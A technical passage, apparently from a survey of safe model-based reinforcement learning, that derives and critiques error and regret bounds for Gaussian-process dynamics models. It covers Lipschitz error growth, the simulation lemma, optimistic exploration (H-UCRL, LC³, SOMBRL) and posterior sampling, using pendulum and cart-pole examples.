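Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, avoid both $B$ and $\gamma$ by assuming that $f$ is drawn at random from the Gaussian process. They object that the constants in the norm-based bounds are hard to calculate and that the RKHS excludes the rougher functions that the Gaussian process generates.

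Under this assumption, $f(z)$ given the data is Gaussian with mean $\mu_n(z)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$, regardless of how the agent used earlier measurements to choose later ones. A proof only has to extend this result from one pair $z$ to all pairs.

Lederer and colleagues do so with a grid. They cover the input space with $M$ balls of radius $\tau$, apply the Gaussian tail bound at the centres, and use a union bound over the $M$ centres. Between the centres, they limit how much $f$, $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ can change. For four coordinates this gives

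$$|f(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le\sqrt{2\ln(4M/\delta)}\;\sigma_n(z)+\text{offset}(\tau)\quad\text{for all } z .$$

A finer grid makes the offset smaller and $M$ larger. For a cube with sides of length 1 and $d_z$ inputs, $M$ is at most $(1+1/\tau)^{d_z}$, so the factor grows only like the square root of $\ln(1/\tau)$. The method also needs a Lipschitz constant for $f$, which an engineer can often get from physics. If not, the paper derives one from the prior. That constant is very loose, exceeding 250 for a cube with five inputs, a length scale of 1, and a slope with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The looseness does no harm because the bound multiplies the constant by $\tau$, which a finer grid makes smaller.

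The bound on how much $\sigma_n$ can change between grid points is more of a problem, because it grows with the number of measurements. For the cart-pole's five inputs, 2,500 measurements and $\sigma=0.1$, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires $\tau\approx3\times10^{-10}$. The width factor is then about 15, which the norm-based formula with $B=2$ reaches when $\gamma$ is about 80. The Bayesian band is therefore wider for simple systems and narrower for complicated ones and for long experiments with Matérn kernels, where $\gamma$ grows fastest.

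The theorem covers one data set, so an agent that learns over many episodes also has to divide $\delta$ among them. Giving episode $n$ a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ keeps the total at $\delta$ and raises the factor after 50 episodes from 15.1 to only 15.6.

The 2019 paper also proves that enough well-distributed data make the error bound arbitrarily small. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) adds an upper limit on the posterior variance that depends on the number of nearby measurements, and uses it to derive how fast the variance falls as data accumulate.

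The drawback of the Bayesian interval is that $1-\delta$ is again an average over the prior. When the agent reacts to earlier noise, the interval still has the right coverage averaged over motors of every strength, but for the disconnected motor it can miss the true value in most runs. The norm-based band keeps its coverage for that motor too, if $B$ is valid.

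## Lipschitz continuity and the growth of error along a trajectory

A calibrated band bounds the error of one predicted step, but reward and cost depend on a whole episode, in which each prediction starts from the state that the previous one produced. If the model puts the pendulum's speed at 5.50 when it is 5.51, the next prediction starts from the wrong speed and adds its own error. Curi and colleagues point out that calibration places the true state inside the one-step band around a planned trajectory only for the first step.

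Proofs bound the accumulated error using either a limit on how fast two nearby trajectories can separate or the fact that noise makes nearby predictions hard to tell apart.

### Following the error from step to step

Suppose the same policy $\pi$ runs on the true system $f^*$ and on a model $f$, from the same starting state and with the same noise. Let $s_t$ be the true state, $\hat s_t$ the model's state and $e_t$ the distance between them. The noise cancels in the difference. Adding and subtracting the true next state from $\hat s_t$ gives

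$$e_{t+1}\le\|f^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))-f^*(\hat s_t,\pi(\hat s_t))\|+\|f^*(\hat s_t,\pi(\hat s_t))-f(\hat s_t,\pi(\hat s_t))\|\le L\,e_t+w .$$

The first term is the old error after one more step of the true dynamics. The Lipschitz constant $L$ caps how much the true next state can change per unit change of the current state, including the policy's reaction to that change. The second term is the model's new error, which is at most $w$ (without a subscript, unlike the noise $w_t$). Since $e_0=0$,

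$$e_T\le w\,(1+L+\dots+L^{T-1})=w\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}\quad\text{for } L\neq 1.$$

| Steps, with $w=0.01$ | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 455 |

For $L=0.9$ the error never exceeds $w/(1-L)=0.1$, however long the episode. For $L=1.2$ the bound grows exponentially, and some systems reach it. For example, if the true next state is $1.2s+a$, the model's prediction is always 0.01 too high, and the policy ignores the state, then the error after 20 steps equals the bound, about 1.9.

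A policy that reacts to the state can lower $L$. With $a=-0.3s$, the next state is $0.9s$, so $L$ drops from 1.2 to 0.9. Published proofs usually leave out this benefit because they bound $L$ using separate constants $L_f$ for the dynamics and $L_\pi$ for the policy. For Euclidean distances, the bound is $L\le L_f\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2}$. (Curi and colleagues print $L_\pi$ without the square, which makes the bound too small if $L_\pi>1$.) *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* measures distance by the largest coordinate and gets $L_f(1+L_\pi)$. Both bounds increase with $L_\pi$, even when the policy's reactions reduce the error. In the example, $L_f=\sqrt{1.2^2+1}=1.56$ and $L_\pi=0.3$, so the Euclidean formula gives 1.63. The error bound after 20 steps is then 280, compared with 0.09 for $L=0.9$.

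The error bound also depends on the units. For a frictionless pendulum with a one-metre rod, 0.05-second steps and a torque that ignores the state, $L$ is about 1.29 if a radian counts as much as a radian per second, and 1.16 if it counts 3.1 times as much. If the model errs only in the speed, by at most 0.01 radians per second per step, this change of units alone lowers the bound on the speed error after 20 steps from 5.9 to 1.1 radians per second.

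### Which functions have to be Lipschitz

The recursion requires Lipschitz dynamics, so that a small error in the state stays small after one step, and a Lipschitz policy, so that a small error in the state does not lead to a very different action. The reward and cost must also be Lipschitz, so that the distances between states bound the difference in $J_r$ or $J_c$.

The pendulum's cost changes by at most 1 for each radian per second, so the error in the expected total cost is at most the sum of the $e_t$. With $w=0.01$ and 20 steps, that sum is 1.1 for $L=0.9$ and 8.3 for $L=1.2$, both above the budget of 0.1. Even for $L=0.9$, $w$ would have to be below 0.0009 to keep the sum within the budget. The quadratic reward is Lipschitz only on a bounded set of states and actions. A cost of 1 for every step above 6 radians per second is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at that speed.

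The posterior standard deviation $\sigma_n$ must be Lipschitz for a less obvious reason. If $f$ and $f^*$ both lie in the band, they differ by at most $2\beta_n\sigma_n$ in each coordinate. The recursion evaluates this difference on the model's trajectory, but the agent collects its data on the real one, so only there can a proof show that $\sigma_n$ shrinks. Curi and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant $L_\sigma$ of $\sigma_n$ to move from one trajectory to the other. With the corrected square, their recursion becomes

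$$e_{t+1}\le\Big(L+2\beta_nL_\sigma\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2}\Big)e_t+2\beta_n\|\sigma_n(z_t)\| ,$$

where $z_t$ is the state-action pair on the real trajectory.

The width factor now affects the growth rate. With a squared-exponential kernel and $\lambda=\eta=1$, $\sigma_n$ can rise by almost 1 per unit of distance next to a well-measured pair. For $\beta_n=9$ and $L_\sigma=1$, the bound multiplies the error by more than 18 at every step, so the bound on an error from the first step grows by a factor of more than $10^{23}$ by step 20. Curi and colleagues also add 1 to the growth rate to simplify the final formula, which makes their bound exponential even for a stable system. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* likewise adds the Lipschitz constant of the band's width to $L$.

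Curi and colleagues call their continuity assumption "not restrictive" because common Gaussian processes and neural networks produce Lipschitz predictions and the designer chooses the policy class. This is a fair argument that Lipschitz constants exist, but it does not show that they are small enough for a useful bound.

### Lipschitz constants from the kernel

A bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of $f$ (again one coordinate of $f^*$) limits how fast $f$ can change. By the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

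$$|f(z)-f(z')|\le B\,d_k(z,z'),\qquad d_k(z,z')=\sqrt{k(z,z)+k(z',z')-2k(z,z')} .$$

The quantity $d_k$ is the distance between $k(\cdot,z)$ and $k(\cdot,z')$ in the RKHS. Two pairs with similarity 0.95 are $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$ apart, which is why a function with values +1 and −1 at such pairs needed a norm of at least 6.3.

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this inequality as folklore. The inequality implies that every function in the space is Lipschitz with respect to $d_k$. But the recursion uses ordinary distance, so we also need a constant $C$ with $d_k(z,z')\le C\|z-z'\|$. The Lipschitz constant is then at most $BC$.

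| Kernel with $k(z,z)=1$ | $d_k$ at a small distance $r$ | Lipschitz constant of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | $r/\sqrt\eta$ | at most $B/\sqrt\eta$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$, length scale $\ell$ | $\sqrt3\,r/\ell$ | at most $\sqrt3B/\ell$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=1/2$, length scale $\ell$ | $\sqrt{2r/\ell}$ | no bound |

The last kernel is itself Lipschitz, but some functions in its RKHS are not. On a bounded interval, $|x|^{3/4}$ has a square-integrable derivative and therefore a finite norm, yet it is infinitely steep at zero. In general, Fiedler proves that if a kernel changes by at most $L_k$ per unit of distance, then

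$$|f(z)-f(z')|\le B\sqrt{2L_k\,\|z-z'\|} .$$

The square root makes this bound too weak for tracking errors over many steps. If $B\sqrt{2L_k}=1$, an error of 0.000001 could grow to 0.001 after one step, 0.03 after two and 0.18 after three, even if the model made no new errors.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* cites Fiedler for the claim that Lipschitz kernels, including Matérn kernels, make $f^*$ Lipschitz. This holds for the first two kernels in the table but not for the third. Fiedler also wrongly claims that every function in a kernel's space is Lipschitz if the kernel is a sum of products $f_i(x)f_i(x')$ whose factors share a Lipschitz constant. The kernel $\min(x,x')$ on the interval from 0 to 1 is such a sum, built from sine waves with slopes of at most $\sqrt2$, but its space contains $x^{3/4}$, which is not Lipschitz. The proof bounds a sum of absolute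 values by the square root of the sum of squares, although the sum of absolute values is larger.

Even where the norm bound gives a valid Lipschitz constant, physics may give a smaller one. With $B=2$ and $\eta=1$, the kernel allows the change in the pendulum's speed to vary by up to 2 per radian, whereas gravity makes it vary by at most 0.49.

A Lipschitz constant does not bound the norm. If the pendulum's motor clips commands at its maximum torque, the next speed has a kink as a function of the command. This function is still Lipschitz, but it has no finite norm under a squared-exponential kernel. A smooth function can also have a small slope and a large norm. The slope of $0.2\sin(5x)$ never exceeds 1, but the squared-exponential norm penalises such fast oscillations heavily. LoSBO needs only a Lipschitz constant for safety, so it can handle functions that the norm-based theorems exclude.

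### The simulation lemma

Kakade and colleagues use the Gaussian noise to bound the error in expected cost, without assuming that the dynamics, the policy or the cost is Lipschitz. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the model's predicted mean is 0.01 away from the true mean, the two distributions of the next state overlap by 96 percent. We can then draw the two next states jointly so that they are identical in 96 percent of cases, while each still has the correct distribution. When they are identical, no error carries over to the next step. If we instead used the same noise in both systems, the next states would always be 0.01 apart.

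The proof changes one transition at a time. Imagine a system that follows $f^*$ for the first $t$ steps and the model $f$ from then on. For $t=0$ this is the model, and for $t=T$ it is the true system. Going from $t$ to $t+1$ changes a single transition. Let $V_{t+1}(s)$ be the expected cost from step $t+1$ to the end of the episode when the system starts in $s$ and follows $f$. Summing the changes gives

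$$J_c(\pi,f^*)-J_c(\pi,f)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\mathbb E_{w_t}V_{t+1}(f^*(z_t)+w_t)-\mathbb E_{w_t}V_{t+1}(f(z_t)+w_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where the outer expectation is over trajectories of the true system.

Each term compares the averages of one function under two Gaussians. If the cost of a step lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, then $V_{t+1}$ lies between 0 and $TC_{\max}$. The two averages differ by at most $TC_{\max}$ times the share of the distributions that does not overlap. That share is at most $0.4\,\|f^*(z_t)-f(z_t)\|/\sigma$. Dropping the 0.4 gives the version that Vignola and colleagues use:

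$$|J_c(\pi,f^*)-J_c(\pi,f)|\le\frac{TC_{\max}}{\sigma}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|f^*(z_t)-f(z_t)\|\Big].$$

The function $V_{t+1}$ may be discontinuous in the state, but its average over Gaussian noise is continuous, so the noise provides the smoothness that the recursion had to assume. The proof also works with $f$ and $f^*$ swapped, so the expectation can be taken over the model's trajectories as well. We can therefore evaluate $\sigma_n$ along either system's trajectories, and $\sigma_n$ does not have to be Lipschitz.

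If the model is within $\zeta$ of $f^*$ in each of $d_s$ coordinates at every pair, the bound becomes $\sqrt{d_s}\,T^2C_{\max}\zeta/\sigma$. One factor of $T$ counts the transitions, and the other counts the steps whose cost a wrong transition can affect. For $T=20$, four coordinates, $\sigma=0.1$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the expected cost changes by at most

$$\frac{2\cdot 20^2\cdot 1}{0.1}\,\zeta=8000\,\zeta .$$

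This would fall to about $1500\,\zeta$ if we kept the 0.4 and counted only the steps that remain after each transition. Vignola and colleagues use the looser form to decide how far to lower the cost budget in advance.

The total cost cannot exceed 20, so $8000\,\zeta$ is informative only if $\zeta$ is below 0.0025. With a width factor of 9, the agent would need about 130,000 measurements at a single pair to make the band that narrow there.

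The pendulum's cost has no maximum $C_{\max}$, because Gaussian noise can produce any speed. The original lemma of Kakade and colleagues covers this case. It replaces $C_{\max}$ with $S$, the expected square of the total cost on the true system:

$$J_c(\pi,f^*)-J_c(\pi,f)\le\sqrt{TS}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\min\Big\{\frac{\|f^*(z_t)-f(z_t)\|^2}{\sigma^2},\,1\Big\}\Big]} .$$

The proof is difficult because a wrong model may predict enormous costs from some states. Kakade and colleagues therefore stop the comparison at the first step where the model's expected remaining cost is at least as high as the true one. Before that step, the model's expected remaining cost is lower, so the true system's costs bound it. The result limits only how far the model can underestimate the cost, which is the dangerous error for safety. An exponent in a supporting lemma is too small by a factor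 of two, and correcting it raises the bound by a factor of at most about 1.2.

### Quadratic against exponential growth

Vignola and colleagues chose Gaussian noise to avoid an error that grows exponentially with the horizon. How much this helps depends on $L$ and $T$. The values in the table are for four coordinates, noise of 0.1, and a cost that is at most 1 per step and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance.

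| Steps | Recursion, $L=0.9$ | Recursion, $L=1.2$ | Simulation lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $220\,\zeta$ | $1700\,\zeta$ | $8000\,\zeta$ |
| 50 | $800\,\zeta$ | $450{,}000\,\zeta$ | $50{,}000\,\zeta$ |
| 100 | $1800\,\zeta$ | $4.1$ billion $\zeta$ | $200{,}000\,\zeta$ |

When the policy stabilises the system, the recursion gives the smaller bound at every horizon in the table. For $L=1.2$, its bound is still smaller at 20 steps but far larger at 50. A designer can use whichever bound is smaller when both sets of assumptions hold. General theorems about learning cannot assume a stabilising policy, and the growth rate also contains $\beta_n$, so the simulation lemma usually gives the better bound in those theorems.

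### What the lemma requires of the noise

The confidence band only requires sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but the simulation lemma requires a stronger assumption. For example, noise that is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability is sub-Gaussian, but if the model's mean is off by one millionth, the predicted and true next states never coincide. The bounded-cost version would still work, with a different constant, for noise spread evenly over an interval, because a slightly shifted interval still overlaps most of the original. Kakade and colleagues assume that Gaussian noise is added to the next state, and leave other kinds of disturbance to future work.

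The bound also gets worse as the noise gets smaller. With $\sigma=0.01$ instead of 0.1, $8000\,\zeta$ becomes $80{,}000\,\zeta$, and without noise the lemma gives no useful bound. For some costs this effect is real, even though a system with less noise is easier to predict. Suppose every step above 6 radians per second costs 1, and the model predicts 5.9999 when the true speed is 6.0001. Without noise, the model misses the entire cost of that step, but with noise of 0.1, its expected cost is wrong by less than 0.001. For a Lipschitz cost and a stable system, the recursion still gives a good bound when there is no noise.

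When the noise level $\sigma$ is uncertain, a safety proof that uses both the confidence band and the simulation lemma needs upper and lower bounds on it. Assuming too little noise makes the band too narrow, while assuming too much makes the lemma underestimate the effect of model errors.

The noise must also affect every coordinate in which the models' predictions differ. Gusts and motor jitter disturb a pendulum's speed directly, but its angle only through the speed. If two models predict different angles and the angle has no noise of its own, their next states never coincide. The lemma still works if every model calculates the next angle from the current angle and speed by the same exact rule, because the predictions then differ only in the speed.

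For a limit that applies to every state, such as a speed limit, the same argument bounds a probability. If the model's mean is never off by more than 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two systems separate at some point in 20 steps with probability at most 0.08. The probability of exceeding the speed limit during those steps therefore differs by at most 0.08 between the model and the true system. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* assumes bounded noise and requires the constraints to hold for every possible disturbance, not just with high probability, so it has to track the states themselves and relies on Lipschitz constants.

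## From shrinking uncertainty to a bound on the number of episodes

How many episodes does an agent need before its policy is nearly as good as the best one? This section leaves the speed limit aside and lets the agent try any policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the largest expected reward $J_r(\pi,f^*)$. The *regret* after $N$ episodes is the total reward the agent lost by not using $\pi^*$ from the start:

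$$R_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[J_r(\pi^*,f^*)-J_r(\pi_n,f^*)\big].$$

If $R_N\le C\sqrt N$, the average loss per episode is at most $\varepsilon$ once $N$ reaches $C^2/\varepsilon^2$. A policy picked at random from the first $N$ then has an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$. When regret grows more slowly than $N$, the average performance converges to the optimum. Curi and colleagues conclude that the performance of the chosen policies itself converges, but this does not strictly follow. An agent that failed in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever would have regret of order $\sqrt N$, yet its performance would not converge.

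### Planning with the most favourable model

The classic way to bound regret is optimism. Before episode $n$, the agent chooses a policy and a plausible model together, so that their combined predicted reward is as large as possible:

$$(\pi_n,f_n)=\arg\max_{\pi,\;f\in\mathcal M_{n-1}}J_r(\pi,f).$$

If the plausible set contains $f^*$, the pair $(\pi^*,f^*)$ was one of the options, so $J_r(\pi^*,f^*)\le J_r(\pi_n,f_n)$. Subtracting the reward that the agent really earns gives

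$$J_r(\pi^*,f^*)-J_r(\pi_n,f^*)\ \le\ J_r(\pi_n,f_n)-J_r(\pi_n,f^*).$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown best policy and only compares two models under the policy the agent ran. The agent's loss in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimated its own policy. A small overestimate means the policy is nearly optimal, while a large one means the model was wrong somewhere along the trajectory, where the agent has just collected data.

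An agent that plans with the mean model lacks this protection. Suppose the mean model wrongly predicts that the motor is too weak to swing the pendulum up. The agent leaves the motor off, the pendulum hangs still as predicted, and the agent never collects a measurement that would reveal the error.

### Counting the surprises

The simulation lemma turns the overestimate into a sum of one-step errors. If the reward of each step lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then

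$$J_r(\pi_n,f_n)-J_r(\pi_n,f^*)\le\frac{TR_{\max}}{\sigma}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|f_n(z_t)-f^*(z_t)\|\Big],$$

with the expectation over trajectories of the real system. Both functions lie in the band, so they differ by at most $2\beta_{n-1}\sigma_{n-1}(z_t)$ in each coordinate. If all $d_s$ coordinates share a kernel, the norm is at most $2\sqrt{d_s}\,\beta_{n-1}\sigma_{n-1}(z_t)$.

It remains to bound the sum of the standard deviations at the pairs the agent visits. Assume for now that the agent updates its model after every step, and number its $m=NT$ measurements from 1 to $m$. Measurement $i$ adds $\tfrac12\ln(1+\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)/\sigma^2)$ to the information about $f^*$, and the total cannot exceed the maximum information gain $\gamma$. With $k(z,z)\le1$, every variance lies between 0 and 1. On that interval the logarithm lies above the straight line joining its endpoints,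 so

$$\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)\le\frac{\ln\!\big(1+\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)/\sigma^2\big)}{\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)\le\frac{2\gamma}{\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)} .$$

For $\sigma=0.1$ the right-hand side is $0.43\,\gamma$, so with $\gamma=20$ the squared standard deviations sum to at most 8.7. The agent can therefore take at most 34 measurements where the standard deviation exceeds 0.5, and at most 866 where it exceeds 0.1, however it chooses them. An optimistic agent can be badly wrong only at state-action pairs with a large standard deviation, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

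The regret depends on the standard deviations and not their squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\sum_i\sigma_{i-1}(z_i)\le\sqrt{m\sum_i\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)}$, and putting the pieces together yields

$$R_N\ \le\ \frac{2\sqrt{d_s}\,TR_{\max}\,\beta_N}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma NT}{\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)}} .$$

Since $\beta_N$ grows like $\sqrt{2\gamma}$, the regret is of order $T^{3/2}\gamma\sqrt N$. The average loss per episode is then of order $T^{3/2}\gamma/\sqrt N$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $T^3\gamma^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

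Because $\gamma$ grows with $N$, halving $\varepsilon$ takes more than the fourfold increase in episodes that would suffice if $\gamma$ were constant. For the pendulum's three inputs and a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$, $\gamma$ grows like $N^{3/8}$. The bound on the average loss then shrinks only like $N^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many episodes. With $\nu=3/2$, $\gamma$ grows like $\sqrt N$, and the bound does not shrink.

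The constants are also very large. For the cart-pole with 20 steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma=0.1$, $\gamma=20$ and $\beta_N=9$, the bound is about $95{,}000\sqrt N$. No episode can lose more than 20, so the bound is uninformative until about 22 million episodes. It would guarantee an average loss of at most 1 only after 9 billion episodes, even if $\gamma$ stayed at 20.

### Updating the model only between episodes

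The agent updates its model only after each episode, so the regret bound uses the standard deviation from the start of the episode, which can be out of date. If the pendulum visited the same unfamiliar state-action pair at all 20 steps, the squares of these standard deviations would sum to 20, compared with 1.04 if the model were updated after every step.

Curi and colleagues solve this by treating each position in the episode separately. For example, the fifth steps of all the episodes give $N$ measurements, and the agent updates its model between any two of them. Data from the other steps can only lower the standard deviations further, so the previous bound applies to the fifth steps, and likewise to every other position. Adding up the $T$ positions multiplies the bound on the sum of squares by $T$ and the regret bound by $\sqrt T$.

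Kakade and colleagues found a cheaper solution. Let $x_n=\sum_t\sigma_{n-1}^2(z_t)/\sigma^2$ be the outdated sum for episode $n$, in units of the noise variance. The data from the episode multiply $\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K)$ by at least $1+x_n$. Since $\min\{x,1\}\le2\ln(1+x)$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\{x_n,1\}\le 2\ln\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K)\le4\gamma .$$

With $\gamma=20$, at most 80 episodes can therefore have $x_n\ge1$. The outdated sum may be far too large in those episodes, but the agent can lose at most the whole episode's reward in each.

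This argument is part of the regret theorem for LC³ (Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control), an algorithm that plans with the most favourable model in the ellipsoid of plausible parameters. The theorem concerns costs, which the agent minimises, and bounds the expected regret by

$$\mathbb E[R_N]\le20\sqrt{2\gamma\,(2\gamma+d_s+\ln N+T)}\;\sqrt{V_{\max}TN},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest expected square of an episode's total cost under any policy. The delay in updating adds $T$ to $2\gamma$ instead of multiplying the sum of squares by $T$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, $V_{\max}$ is at most $T^2$, and the bound is again of order $T^{3/2}\gamma\sqrt N$ once $\gamma$ exceeds $T$ and $d_s$. With the numbers for the cart-pole it comes to about $100{,}000\sqrt N$, so the delay costs almost nothing.

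Because the theorem uses $V_{\max}$, it also covers unbounded costs, such as quadratic ones. Kakade and colleagues prove a better bound for tasks in which the best policy has a low cost. This bound requires that, under every policy, the root mean square of an episode's total cost is at most a fixed multiple of its mean. The leading term is then proportional to the cost of the best policy rather than to $\sqrt{V_{\max}}$. They conjecture that under stronger assumptions the factor $T^{3/2}$ could fall to $T$.

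LC³ assumes a solver for an NP-hard search problem. In their experiments, Kakade and colleagues instead drew models at random from a rescaled posterior. At its best scale, this version always reached the goal of a simulated maze within 50 episodes of 30 steps, first doing so after 25 episodes on average. A random walk never reached the goal in 50 episodes, and neither did PETS, a method that models uncertainty but does not seek it out. The experiment supports directed exploration, but it does not test the theorem, because the agent did not choose its models optimistically.

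### Imagined actions

Curi and colleagues made the optimistic search practical by writing the dynamics as $f=\mu_n+\beta_n\sigma_n\eta$ and searching over $\eta$, whose values range from −1 (the bottom of the band) to 1 (the top). Once the policy is fixed, the state determines the action, so $\eta$ only has to depend on the state. A planner already searches for this kind of function when it looks for a policy, so their algorithm, H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), treats $\eta$ as a set of extra actions, one for each coordinate of the state.

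In simulation, the planner chooses both a torque and where in the band the next state will land, but on the real pendulum the agent applies only the torque. For the pair with similarity 0.8, the band with $\beta_n=2$ puts the change in speed between −0.81 and 1.61. To gain speed, the planner sets the imagined action to 1 and assumes a gain of 1.61. If the real gain is 0.4, the band narrows around that value, and later plans can no longer assume 1.61 there. Imagined actions are not penalized, but they have less effect on the predicted state as $\sigma_n$ shrinks.

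Any planner that handles ordinary actions can solve this enlarged problem, but usually only approximately, whereas the regret theorem assumes an exact solution. The number of action variables rises from one to three for the pendulum and from 6 to 23 for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Sukhija and colleagues consider the increase prohibitive for systems with many state coordinates. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) describe an approximation from later work that needs less computation because it draws several imagined actions at random and keeps the best. They also point out that H-UCRL needs to know the reward function. Their own algorithm learns the next state and the reward with one joint Gaussian process, so it can favour next states that go with high rewards.

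Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL in 2020 on a pendulum task that gives a reward only near the upright position and penalises torque. Small pushes are penalised without earning any reward, so an agent scores better by leaving the motor off than by making them. They compared H-UCRL with greedy planning, which maximises the average reward over the posterior, and with Thompson sampling, which plans with one model drawn from the posterior. Without a penalty, all three learned to swing the pendulum up. With a penalty weight of 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes, and with 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded, both with Gaussian processes and with neural-network ensembles.

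Greedy planning failed because the swing-up works under only some of the plausible models, so its average reward did not outweigh the penalty on torque. The failure of Thompson sampling surprised Curi and colleagues, who tested several explanations and found that larger ensembles barely helped. With a penalty weight of 0.1, ensembles of 20 to 100 networks found a swing-up in one run out of five, and with 0.2 they never did. After the first episode, H-UCRL's planner found a swing-up in simulation, although no single network in its ensemble of five allowed one, because it could combine favorable predictions from different regions of the band. Covering every such combination over $T$ steps would take $5^T$ networks, about 95 trillion for $T=20$.

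Optimism does not always improve performance. All three methods did equally well on two robot-arm tasks with quadratic rewards, which guide the agent from the start. H-UCRL again did better than the other two when the arm earned a reward only close to its goal.

### Why the bound for H-UCRL is so large

The regret theorem for H-UCRL allows any sub-Gaussian noise and relies on the Lipschitz recursion, whose growth rate contains $\beta_n$. Over $T$ steps this gives $\beta_n^T$, or about $\gamma^{T/2}$, and the sum of squares contributes another $\sqrt\gamma$. The bound is of order

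$$C^T\,T^2\,\gamma^{(T+1)/2}\sqrt N,$$

where $C$ collects the Lipschitz constants.

With the growth rate of $\gamma$ for a Matérn kernel, the bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if

$$\frac{T+1}{2}\cdot\frac{d_z}{2\nu+d_z}<\frac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\nu>\frac{T\,d_z}{2}.$$

With 20 steps per episode, $\nu$ has to exceed $10\,d_z$, which is 30 for the pendulum. The functions in the space then have more than 31 derivatives. Engineers use kernels with $\nu$ of 5/2 or less.

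With a squared-exponential kernel the bound is sublinear for every $T$, but only in a formal sense. For the pendulum, $\gamma$ grows like $(\ln NT)^4$, and raising this to the power 10.5 gives $(\ln NT)^{42}$. Ignoring constants, that factor drops below $\sqrt N$ after about $10^{229}$ episodes. (Curi and colleagues print a smaller bound, because they use a single logarithm for $\gamma$, which is the rate for a linear kernel.)

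They also show that $\beta_n$ is raised to the power $T$ because the planner may consider models that don't share the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the true dynamics. If it considers only models that do, the factor $\beta_n^T$ becomes $L^T\beta_n$. But the planner then needs to know $L$, and nobody knows how to search only those models efficiently.

If the noise is Gaussian, the very large power of $\gamma$ can also be avoided. The counting argument at the start of this section used the band, Gaussian noise and a bounded reward, and it did not restrict how abruptly the optimistic model may change between neighbouring states. It therefore covers H-UCRL too, with a regret of order $\gamma\sqrt N$ for fixed $T$. The large power comes from the original proof, and under these assumptions the algorithm is much better than its original theorem suggests.

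### A bonus for uncertainty

Sukhija and colleagues do without the search over models. Their algorithm, SOMBRL (scalable and optimistic model-based RL), plans with the mean model and pays the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain pairs. The simulation lemma also holds with the expectation over trajectories of the mean model, so for every policy

$$J_r(\pi,f^*)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(z_t)+\lambda_n\|\sigma_n(z_t)\|\Big],\qquad\lambda_n=\frac{TR_{\max}\beta_n}{\sigma}.$$

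The right-hand side is an optimistic estimate of the true reward, and an ordinary planner can maximise it without any extra actions. With $\lambda_n=0$ the agent plans greedily, and with a very large $\lambda_n$ it only explores.

The theoretical value of the weight $\lambda_n$ is very large, at 1,800 for the cart-pole with $\beta_n=9$. If the standard deviation is 0.61 in all four coordinates, one step earns a bonus of about 2,200, while the reward for the whole episode is at most 20. The agent would ignore its task until it had removed nearly all uncertainty within reach. Sukhija and colleagues choose the weight separately for their experiments.

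The paper's regret bound is of order $\gamma^{3/2}\sqrt N$, larger than that of LC³ by a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. The extra factor arises because the mean model can mispredict which states the agent will reach, and hence how much bonus it will collect. The bonus already contains one factor of $\beta_n$, and applying the simulation lemma to it adds a second. The paper also proves sublinear regret for tasks with discounted rewards and for agents that are never reset.

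The simpler planning problem is a clear advantage in practice. SOMBRL learned tasks from camera images, and it taught a radio-controlled car to slide into a parking space in 20 trials, with better results from less data than the previous best method. These experiments used neural networks, while the theorem covers Gaussian processes. Sukhija and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to other calibrated models, but applying it to these networks would first require showing that they are calibrated.

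### Drawing one model from the posterior

*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the factor $\gamma$ to $\sqrt\gamma$. It assumes that $f^*$ is a random draw from the agent's Gaussian-process prior and bounds the *Bayesian regret*, which is the regret averaged over such draws. Before each episode, the agent draws one model $f_n$ from the posterior and runs the best policy for that model.

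Given the data so far, $f_n$ and $f^*$ have the same distribution. The best achievable reward therefore has the same expectation under both, and

$$\mathbb E\big[J_r(\pi^*,f^*)\big]=\mathbb E\big[J_r(\pi_n,f_n)\big].$$

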